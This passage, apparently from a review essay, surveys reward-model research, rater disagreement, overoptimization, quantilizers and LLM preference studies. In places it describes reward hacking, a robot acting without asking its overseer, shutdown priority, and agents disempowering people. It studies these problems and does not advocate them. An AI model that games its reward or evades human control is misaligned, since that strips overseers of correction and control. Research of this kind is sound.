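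Further comparisons can reveal the difference, but a single score can't represent it. Suppose half of a group of diners prefer lemon sorbet to apple pie and half prefer the pie. Nine in ten like the pie better with whipped cream, but adding the cream changes nobody's choice between pie and sorbet. The table shows the closest fit a Bradley-Terry model can achieve if it learns from equal numbers of votes on each pair.

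| Comparison | Actual votes | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pie with cream over plain pie | 90% | 76% |
| Pie with cream over sorbet | 50% | 64% |
| Plain pie over sorbet | 50% | 36% |

The model has to score the pie with cream above the plain pie, so it can't also score both equal to the sorbet. The resulting scores are a compromise that gets all three comparisons wrong.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is acceptable. A reward model that learns only from comparisons therefore has nothing like the disaster threshold of 4 in the constitution example.

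The formula is still in use. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with it on up to 26 million comparisons. The best of them outperformed all earlier open models on seven benchmarks.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested how well ten language models predicted people's choices in a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic. All of them scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors could be due to raters who had no clear preference. But the best score rose to 0.84 when Oprea and Bâra also gave the models four simple measurements, such as the response's length and toxicity, so at least some of the errors were due to the models' own limitations.

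### Pairs that split the raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people rated each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

Few of these disputes were about deep values. About 40% involved disagreement over how long a response should be. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disputes, and mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other.

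We might hope that a reward model would give disputed responses similar scores. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap in score than a pair on which raters agreed. If the gap carried no information about disputes, this would happen half the time. For standard reward models, including two large public ones, it happened between 40% and 49% of the time, so they were at least as decisive about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not help. (Reward models that predict a spread of scores did somewhat better.)

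The models treated agreed ties differently from disputed pairs. One model gave its favorite response an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, but 66% when most raters called the pair a tie. The models scored disputed pairs more like pairs with a clear winner, although in theory a reward model should score sharp disagreement and indifference the same way. This is probably because tied responses tend to resemble each other, while disputed ones differ in obvious ways such as length. A model that has learned an average preference for longer responses from other pairs then applies it to the disputed ones.

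Zhang and colleagues found the same decisiveness in a language model prompted to act as a judge. In one dataset, it picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs, 73% of pairs with an agreed winner and 43% of agreed ties. When one response in a disputed pair complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. The researchers then used one of their own models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a public benchmark. In 21 of these, the dispute was about whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance in all 21.

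The automated judge leaned in only one direction on these requests, even though human raters were divided. This is good evidence for the worsening argument's claim that a system applies its tie-breaker consistently and at scale.

### When several answers are acceptable

Choosing one response does less harm if the others were no better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts about local topics such as religion, language and work. Some questions of this kind have more than one good answer. For instance, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if we mean the Federation of Malaya and from 1963 if we mean the formation of Malaysia.

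Three participants judged each prompt, marking each of three responses acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A system that kept only the most accepted response would discard other acceptable ones. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, it would keep the practical advice and discard a response that explained the tension between national identity and office habits.

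The 79% figure mainly reflects how often these participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. When all three participants had to accept a response, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded responses had something distinctive to offer, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

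Both sides of the debate can use the result. Chua and colleagues emphasize that selection discards answers people find acceptable, but the same data support the reply that acceptable outcomes are plentiful. Picking one of the three responses at random would have yielded one with majority support 72% of the time. Picking the most accepted response would have done so on 106 of the 107 prompts, though a count of three votes makes that response look somewhat better than it is.

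The loss is more serious if a system keeps discarding the same kind of answer. In the study, the response labeled A came first on 57 prompts and B on 36, even though participants accepted B more often overall. On 44 prompts no response was the sole favorite, so an arbitrary rule for breaking ties may account for much of A's lead. However, Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. If a reward model scored two responses almost equally, training a language model on those scores would do little to make it stop giving either one, especially with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

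### Length, jargon and vagueness

Surface features may help explain why reward models are decisive about disputed pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. The researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

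In these conflicts, the reward models tended to favor responses with more of a feature, and people tended to slightly favor those with less. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Reward models chose the longer response 60% of the time, while human majorities chose it 34% of the time.

Whether such a conflict is a mistake depends on how firmly people held their view, which varied a lot between features. The study's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%.

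| Feature | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | 86% |
| Structure | 81% |
| Jargon | 77% |
| Flattery | 74% |
| Length | 72% |

For flattery and length, raters agreed with each other about half the time, as coin tosses would, though the option to vote for a tie lowers that figure. A two-to-one majority on such a pair is weak evidence that people have a preference that the reward model could get wrong. The comparison also leaves out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, where people are most likely to have no preference.

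The reward models were much more clearly wrong about vagueness. The researchers, who did the rating themselves, mostly agreed that specific answers to technical questions were better, and the models' scores conflicted with their judgments on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature lost. Conflicts over vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points, but conflicts over length fell by only about 3, well within the margin of error. This is what we would expect if the vagueness problem was mostly a correctable mistake and the length problem was partly a lack of agreement about what to correct. With about 100 pairs per feature, though, other explanations are possible.

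### Optimization and disagreement between reward models

Another claim in the worsening argument is that optimization moves the world toward the unsettled region. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide the closest test in *Helping or Herding?*, which uses disagreement between reward models. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again varying the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size, all trained on the same feedback.

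On comparisons like those in training, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones judged summaries correctly 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more when the researchers used them to select responses. When one reward model chose the best of several summaries, the others gave its choice lower scores, and the gap was much wider for those with a different pretraining seed. With 16 responses to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time. Training a language model against one reward model also made them all agree less on how to rank the language model's responses, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

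So optimization did increase disagreement. But even harmless selection reduces the correlation between two scores, because the remaining options are all good and differ only slightly. A drop in other judges' scores is more worrying. Under reinforcement learning, the reward sometimes kept rising while the score from a larger T5 reward model fell. The larger model was trained on the same feedback and may have shared some of the errors. Scores from a separate language model without that training showed more decline.

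The experiment's 25 reward models all learned from the same raters, so their disagreements were training artifacts and did not represent different human values. The disagreements show which responses the feedback gave too little guidance on, and people may have clear preferences about many of those.

Combining reward models improved a language model's summaries, as judged by the larger T5 model. The language model generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward score. When a single reward model did the scoring, the chosen summary beat the language model's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% if the five shared a pretraining seed, and to 90% if their seeds differed.

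But averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. After reinforcement learning against a combined reward, about half of an assistant's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, although the ones raters preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. In these cases, optimization moved toward responses on which the reward models agreed, so checking for disagreement would have given no warning.

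Eisenstein and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking, meaning that the system exploits errors in the reward. It is unclear whether favoring lists was such an error, because the feedback showed no preference for or against them and raters often disagree about format. It is equally possible that several reward models happened to break ties in favor of lists. The loss of numbers from factual summaries looks more like a plain mistake.

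Shared errors may be common among public reward models too. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on a popular benchmark used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Combining several of them could therefore provide less protection than combining the same number of independently built models.

### Overoptimization when the right answer is known

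In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the problem of judging quality by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels, then measured how the gold score changed as they optimized against a proxy.

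The gold score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these formulas:

choosing the best of *n* responses: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to the starting level at *d* = α/β. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, quality would peak with about 150 responses to choose from and return to its starting level with about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it still worked with 60,000.

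Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization. Using a larger language model to generate the responses barely changed the amount of overoptimization. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

They conclude, as Kwa and colleagues later did, that simple noise independent of quality can't explain the decline. They suspect the proxies learned rules, such as "longer answers are better", that fail outside familiar cases.

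The gold model gives every response a number, so any two responses can be compared. The decline therefore happened without any indeterminacy, and the experiment can't show whether indeterminate values would make it better or worse. The study also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, including the philosophically difficult kinds. Gao and colleagues describe this related gap as the study's main limitation.

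Later work suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the GPT-3 models Gao and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they gave no explicit formula for its effect. The newer paper focuses on measuring how much overoptimization limits the performance a system can achieve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

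These results are compatible with recent tests by Gui and colleagues, who rarely saw a decline when choosing among 32 responses. Gao's curves also rise at first, and 32 responses may be too few to reach the peak.

Some newer reward models write a verdict, often with reasons, instead of producing a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines how their size affects the language models trained with them. A written verdict could be "these are equally good" or "people will disagree about this". But the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could declare a tie, and in one of the two datasets it did so no more often on disputed pairs than on agreed ones.

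### Separating errors from missing preferences

A reward model can give a bad response a high score because it is wrong about a question that people's values settle, or because its score favors one answer to a question those values leave open. Gao's design includes only the first kind of case, while the studies with human raters mix the two.

A version of Gao's experiment could use two gold models, each representing one admissible value function and supplying half the labels where they disagree. If optimizing the proxy eventually lowered both gold scores, the result would be determinately worse. If it raised one and lowered the other, the result would be better under one admissible value function and worse under the other. Researchers could then make the gold models disagree more often and measure whether both scores fell more or less often. This would come close to testing whether indeterminacy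 makes a catastrophe more likely.

The simplest step with human raters would be to ask the same people again later. Raters with a firm preference should usually repeat their choice, while others may switch. If many switch, researchers could apply Chang's test by slightly improving one response, perhaps by correcting a small mistake, and asking again. Raters who considered the responses exactly equal should now choose the improved one. If the raters' choices hardly change, the responses were probably never equal, and giving them the same score would also be a mistake.

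## Systems built to represent the absence of a verdict

A reward model always scores one response above another or scores them equally, even if the people who supplied the feedback would do neither. So part of the danger may come from the complete ranking rather than from the gaps in human values. If so, developers could reduce that danger by building systems whose objectives have gaps in the same places.

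### Why a complete ranking might be the mistake

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for such systems from population ethics, which compares futures that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field have found sets of plausible conditions that no complete ranking can satisfy. One proof, by Gustaf Arrhenius, works with four worlds like these:

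- Bliss: a billion people with wonderful lives.
- Mixed: the same billion, slightly happier, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Level: as many people as in Mixed, all equally well off, with lives only slightly better than those of the vast group.
- Drab: as many people as in Level, all a little better off, though their lives are still barely worth living.

Mixed seems at least as good as Bliss, since it improves every existing life and adds only lives worth living. Level seems at least as good as Mixed if the added group is large enough, because so many people gain and the inequality disappears. Drab is better than Level because everyone is better off. But many people think some blissful world is at least as good as any number of drab lives. If Bliss is that world, the four judgments together imply that Bliss is better than itself.

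Every complete ranking therefore violates at least one of the four judgments. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open, and proves that leaving only one open is never enough. For example, if only the comparison of Bliss with Drab is open, the other three judgments still imply that Drab is better. A system could instead spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Since each ranking violates at least one judgment, the four judgments' chances of being violated add up to at least 100%, so at least one judgment has a chance of 25% or more.

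This doesn't prove that human values have gaps, because a person can accept one of the violations. Some philosophers, for example, think that enough drab lives would be better than a smaller number of blissful ones. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into high-stakes systems while people disagree so much about it.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will try to disempower others in almost all cases, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of those objectives. There is no proof of either claim, and the second looks doubtful. Suppose an AI's objective leaves open how to weigh welfare against beauty, and extra resources would produce more of both. Taking those resources from people is then better at every weight. Leaving the weights open restrains the AI only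 if its objective also counts people's control over their own affairs, or if a takeover would be better at some weights and worse at others.

### What forced choices do to the evidence

Developers usually collect feedback by having raters pick one of two answers, with no way to reply that the two are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study what this does in an *assistance game*, where a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences only she knows. The robot can act, do nothing or let her decide. They prove that if she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, the robot will do so only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. A person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully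 rational, because she may choose differently the next time.

A made-up example shows how this could matter. A robot is 90% sure that its plan is good. A good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, so acting at once has an expected value of 8. If the person judges plans correctly with probability *p*, letting her decide has an expected value of 10*p* − 1, which is more than 8 only if *p* is above 90%. Now suppose she is always right when she has a preference, but 30% of her recorded choices were between options she couldn't compare, and the robot counts half of those as mistakes. It then estimates that she is right 85% of the time and acts without asking.

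The forced ranking causes the loss of control here, since an "incomparable" button would have kept her in charge. But the robot must also be confident and unaware that some of the choices were forced. If it had been only 60% sure of its plan, it would still have asked her. Wang (2025) objects to such a button in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, arguing that raters would need to distinguish incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty, which takes conceptual training that most people don't have.

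Benavoli and colleagues also want a shutdown instruction to take absolute priority over the robot's task. Thornley's design removes a preference about shutdown, whereas this one adds an infinitely strong preference for obeying. Such a robot would never disobey for the sake of its task, but it would also abandon any amount of useful work for the tiniest increase in its chance of obeying.

### Chang's objection to machine rankings

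Ruth Chang thinks forcing a ranking on options that are on a par already distorts human values, and acting on that distortion at scale is misalignment. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer asks whether a system that forces such rankings would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compares the system to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices is bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted and gives up some rational agency.

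The loss in the analogy is real, though not yet a catastrophe. In the constitution example, a system that weights welfare at 0.5 never makes a choice that is determinately worse than an alternative. But people no longer make the choice themselves, and the scores don't count that loss unless the score for self-government includes it.

The objection also depends on parity. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, a machine may toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. So if Broome is right that the gaps are vagueness, Chang's own account allows a machine to fill them at random.

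### Choosing by the worst admissible score

A system without a single value function still needs a rule for acting. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest score across all admissible functions is highest. With weights on welfare from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest scores are 4.8 for Self-Rule, 4.68 for Stewardship with the cure and 3.2 for Comfortable captivity, so the system picks Self-Rule.

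This rule never selects an option that is determinately worse than another available one, because the better option's worst score would also be higher. In the earlier example with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it also stops the drift from (10, 10) through (17, 5) to (9, 9), because the first step would lower the worst score from 10 to 8.6.

Its weakness is that one extreme function can set the lowest score of every outcome. Suppose someone's values also admit a function on which any society with a machine-drafted constitution is worth 0. Every outcome in the example now has a lowest score of 0, so the rule ranks Self-Rule and Ruin equally. A stricter version, which lets the system act only if no admissible function rates the result as a disaster, would forbid all of them. Doing nothing may not be safe either, if some function rates that as a disaster.

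The rule also compares scores from different functions, which requires a common scale. If the system uses only the two functions at the ends of the range, doubling every score on the one that weights welfare at 0.4 doesn't change that function's ranking, but it raises the lowest score for Stewardship with the cure to 5.52. Self-Rule's lowest score stays at 4.8, so the system switches to Stewardship. If nothing in human values fixes the scale, whoever sets it decides which constitution the system picks.

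### Learning a distribution of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) is the nearest thing to a test of worst-score choice. It studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average chance that a response beats the others.

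This can go badly for minorities. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that mentioning the grant harms each of the 80% who are well off by 1 point, and leaving it out harms each of the other 20% by 10 points. Mentioning it does less harm on average (0.8 points against 2) but loses the vote four to one.

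Their alternative gives each response a spread of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and training fits them to the raters' choices by the formula:

chance that A beats B = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50%. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of scores. With either version, a developer can rank responses by a low percentile of their score distribution, such as the 1st, instead of by the mean. If a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, its 1st percentile is about −1.7. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2, so it ranks above the harmful answer by this measure despite its lower mean.

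The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. They then gave the models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data and method | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
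|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and deviation, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, grid, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, grid, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models that represented the conflict by learning a spread did worse than the standard one until the researchers also changed the rule for choosing. The spread still carried information about the conflict. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data alone and 77% with harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two.

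Most people would say that a chatbot shouldn't help with a jailbreak, so the test concerns a question that human values largely settle. It shows that caution can recover a verdict that mixed data had obscured, which is useful, but it doesn't show that caution can handle a question with no verdict. The test also measures only how reward models rank pairs of answers, not how a chatbot trained on their scores would behave.

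The method has limits even in theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much the person cares. Ranking answers by a low percentile, like the worst admissible score, also gives a few people a lot of power. If 2% of raters strongly object to any mention of evolution, a system that ranks answers by the 1st percentile may follow them.

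### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of cautious system, the quantilizer, which limits the search and leaves the objective unchanged. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer would start from a *base distribution*, such as the trades that human traders might make. It would rank these trades by expected profit, keep the top fraction *q*, and pick one at random in proportion to how likely people were to make it.

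If *q* is 1%, no trade can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the human traders. In general, if *D*(*a*) is the base probability of an action, *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability, and *c*(*a*) is any cost that is never negative, then:

average cost = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [*D*(*a*)/*q*] *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × average cost under the base distribution

So if one human trade in 100,000 would crash the market, the quantilizer's chance of making such a trade is at most one in 1,000, even if crashing the market is the most profitable option and a strong optimizer would do it every time.

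This bound suits indeterminate values unusually well because nobody has to know what the cost is. It holds simultaneously for the cost as each admissible function measures it, so it requires no common scale and no agreement on which function is correct.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. Raising the probability of an output from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% could raise that same probability to at most one in ten billion.

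The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption that people may leave some failures out of the objective, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. Suppose that 20% of human trades illegally use inside information and that these are the most profitable ones. The top 1% of trades could then all be illegal, and the bound rules out nothing because 100 times 20% is more than 100%.

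The risk also grows with repetition. If each of 1,000 independent trades has a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. The cap applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If only one human research plan in a billion would lead to a cure, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing it. Companies that want results beyond what people can do would have a reason to make *q* smaller, which weakens the protection.

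Developers already use something close to a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing *N* options and taking the best is almost as good and easier to implement. This method makes no option more than *N* times as likely as before. The tests by Gui and colleagues, in which choosing among 32 answers rarely did harm, are therefore mild evidence for quantilizers too. But those tasks had checkable answers, and the answers were drawn from a language model, whose unsettled choices reflect training artifacts as well as human writing.

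### Leaving the choice to people

Chang proposes that machines recognize hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to build simplified versions of such systems. In hiring, a system would apply the employer's criteria until it found two candidates who were on a par. It would then prompt the hiring committee to say which values mattered most, and use the answer both to settle that choice and to adjust the algorithm.

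A machine that predicted the committee's answer would not be enough. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports the argument that when people create a reason by committing themselves, that reason doesn't exist until they commit.

The system first has to detect that a choice is hard, and Wang argues that the usual designs can't. A single weighted score always produces a winner or a tie. Another common method lists every option that no other option beats on all counts, but that list can include both preventing a genocide and eating a slice of cake, and choosing between those is not hard. A 50–50 split doesn't show that a choice is hard either, because the system may just lack information.

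Wang's suggestion, so far untested, is a panel of reward models that each weight the objectives in a different permissible way. If they all favor one option, the system acts, and if they conflict, it treats the choice as hard. This is the idea of admissible value functions turned into a design. (Reward-model ensembles usually average several models to cancel their errors, whereas here the disagreement is the point.)

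Someone still has to decide which weights to include. With weights on welfare from 0.4 to 0.6, comfortable captivity never scores higher than self-rule. If the range extends to 0.7, captivity scores higher at that weight, 5.6 to 4.6, and the panel reports a hard choice. A range that is too wide sends people questions their values already settle, while the machine decides questions their values leave open if the range is too narrow.

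Deferral also takes time. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to the driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents, as Wang notes. Where decisions are less urgent, a system that faced a million hard choices a day would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts if each choice took a minute. A large company could afford that, but a minute is hardly enough time for a person to commit to an option.

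People can save time by choosing a rule instead of deciding each case. Wang describes research on how far a donated liver should travel to reach a sicker patient. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, identified those that no other rule beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. The rule policymakers choose then breaks the tie in the same way for every patient, as a learned weight would, but patients can read the rule and campaign to change it.

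### Chance, people or training

A system using any of these methods still has to choose an action. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that incomplete rankings therefore only postpone the problem. The system then has three options. It can use an implicit weighting, which brings back a complete ranking. It can break the tie arbitrarily, which Spizzirri regards as giving up the claim to be aligned. Or it can ask people every time, which doesn't scale.

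Spizzirri is right that something has to decide. But an arbitrary choice between two options is a failure of alignment only if one of them violates human values or if those values require people to make the choice themselves. Otherwise, the remaining question is which tie-breaker does the least harm over many decisions.

Tossing a coin has two advantages over following a learned preference. First, it avoids always sacrificing the same objective. Suppose a system must choose between Stewardship and Self-Rule for each of a million towns. If it has learned a weight of 0.51 on welfare, it puts every town under Stewardship, whereas coin tosses would almost certainly put between 498,000 and 502,000 towns under each. Eckersley makes a similar point about sampling from well-supported actions. Second, a system that accepts a coin toss has no preference about the result, so it has no reason of its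 own to take control of the decision.

But choosing at random is safe only if every option on the list is acceptable. An option that scores 10 on one admissible function and −10 on another can be on the list, because no other option is determinately better, and a random choice may select it. Developers would have to remove such options first, which can leave the list empty.

Random choices can also bring back the drift in which the society lost its cure. If the society draws a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 at random each time it reviews its constitution, it has a 42% chance of moving to Self-Rule at the first review. If it moves, it has a 50% chance of moving back to Stewardship without the cure at the second, so it ends up determinately worse off about 21% of the time. A fixed weight prevents this, and so does Thornley's policy on rejected options, which lets the society keep choosing at random.

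Flipping a coin seems fine for small choices, such as Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. But people have a better claim to decide on a constitution, because they can commit themselves to the result and answer for it. Wang considers letting machines resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives, as people do, but worries that this would make the machines' goals harder to track and more likely to diverge from human ones.

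Unlike a coin, a person breaking a tie can be swayed by how an AI presents the options. Eckersley warns that people are often too slow to question the tools that support their decisions, and an AI that drafts the options and describes their merits can favor one of them without making the final choice. The AI's learned preference would then determine the outcome even though a person formally made the decision. Developers could test for this by having systems with different base models prepare the same choice and checking whether people decide differently.

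## What deployed models do where people disagree or instructions are silent

If an AI's learned preferences can decide open questions, it helps to know what preferences today's models show when people disagree. It also helps to know how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, behave when their instructions don't cover a situation. The two kinds of evidence differ because instructions can leave out things that human values settle. For example, an employer rarely tells a new accountant not to burgle a competitor's office, but nobody considers this an open question.

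### Preferences in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then used the choices to estimate an average value and a spread for each outcome. They used the same formula as Siththaranjan and colleagues did for reward models with a mean and a standard deviation.

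Larger models' choices fit the formula better. A model's preferences form a cycle if it picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

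Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. If human values have gaps, models with complete preferences would rank options that people's values leave unranked. But a model can also become more decisive by getting better at easy comparisons, and the 500 outcomes allow many of these, such as between an asteroid devastating the Earth and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon.

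Larger models also had more similar values, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, but the two findings could both be right, since two models can agree more overall while disagreeing more about one question.

The study's most disturbing results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did this by fitting a curve for each country:

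value of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is exp[(*b*_Japan − *b*_US)/*a*]. This ratio can be large either because the model strongly favors one country or because its choices depend very little on the number of people saved, which makes *a* small. If *a* is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in *b* produces a ratio of about ten to one.

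### How a model shows that it has no preference

Models sometimes chose the same letter even after the researchers swapped the options. For example, a model might answer "A" when A is a kayak and B is a horse, and "A" again when they are swapped, thus choosing each option once. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favored "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how models express indifference when they have to choose. In support, they found that counting such pairs as 50–50 made their estimates much better at predicting the models' other choices.

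The model might have a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent. We could apply Chang's test by adding $10 to the kayak. An exactly indifferent model should now choose the kayak in both orders. If the model still answered "A" both times, the gifts wouldn't be tied, and it would have a gap. The fitted formula can't represent a gap, because it gives every outcome an average value. So the study shows that a complete ranking predicts large models' forced choices well, but not that the models have no gaps.

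Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, the model had to lean toward one country, and it favored some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

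Mazeika and colleagues had already found that the values they estimated for GPT-4o changed little across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and long passages of unrelated programming text. But the model had to choose in all of these checks, so their results are compatible with the other study's finding that GPT-4o's favorites disappeared when it didn't have to pick one.

The forced choices may therefore show how the model breaks ties. This would matter if a hospital used a model to rank patients and gave it no way to report a tie. Most people would say that nationality shouldn't affect who gets treated. If two patients are otherwise equal, choosing either is acceptable, but always choosing the Japanese patient over the American one would be wrong. Steiner's AI seemed wrong for the same reason when it resolved every deadlock in favor of paperclips. The hospital could avoid this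 by having the system break ties at random.

Khan and colleagues found other kinds of instability in five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers to a survey question, or asking for a number instead of an answer's full text, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking them for reasons before a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. The researchers caution that preferences may still be stable in particular cases. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

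### How much models' answers vary

If people are divided on a question, a model could also give varied answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,262 scenarios in which someone with two options asks for advice. The scenarios concern everyday matters such as whether to confront someone or hide one's feelings. For each scenario, ten people chose the action they thought better, and 25 models gave advice 20 times each. The table shows the results for scenarios that divided people about evenly. "Agreement" is the share of answers that favored the more popular action, and the last column is what coin tosses would give on average.

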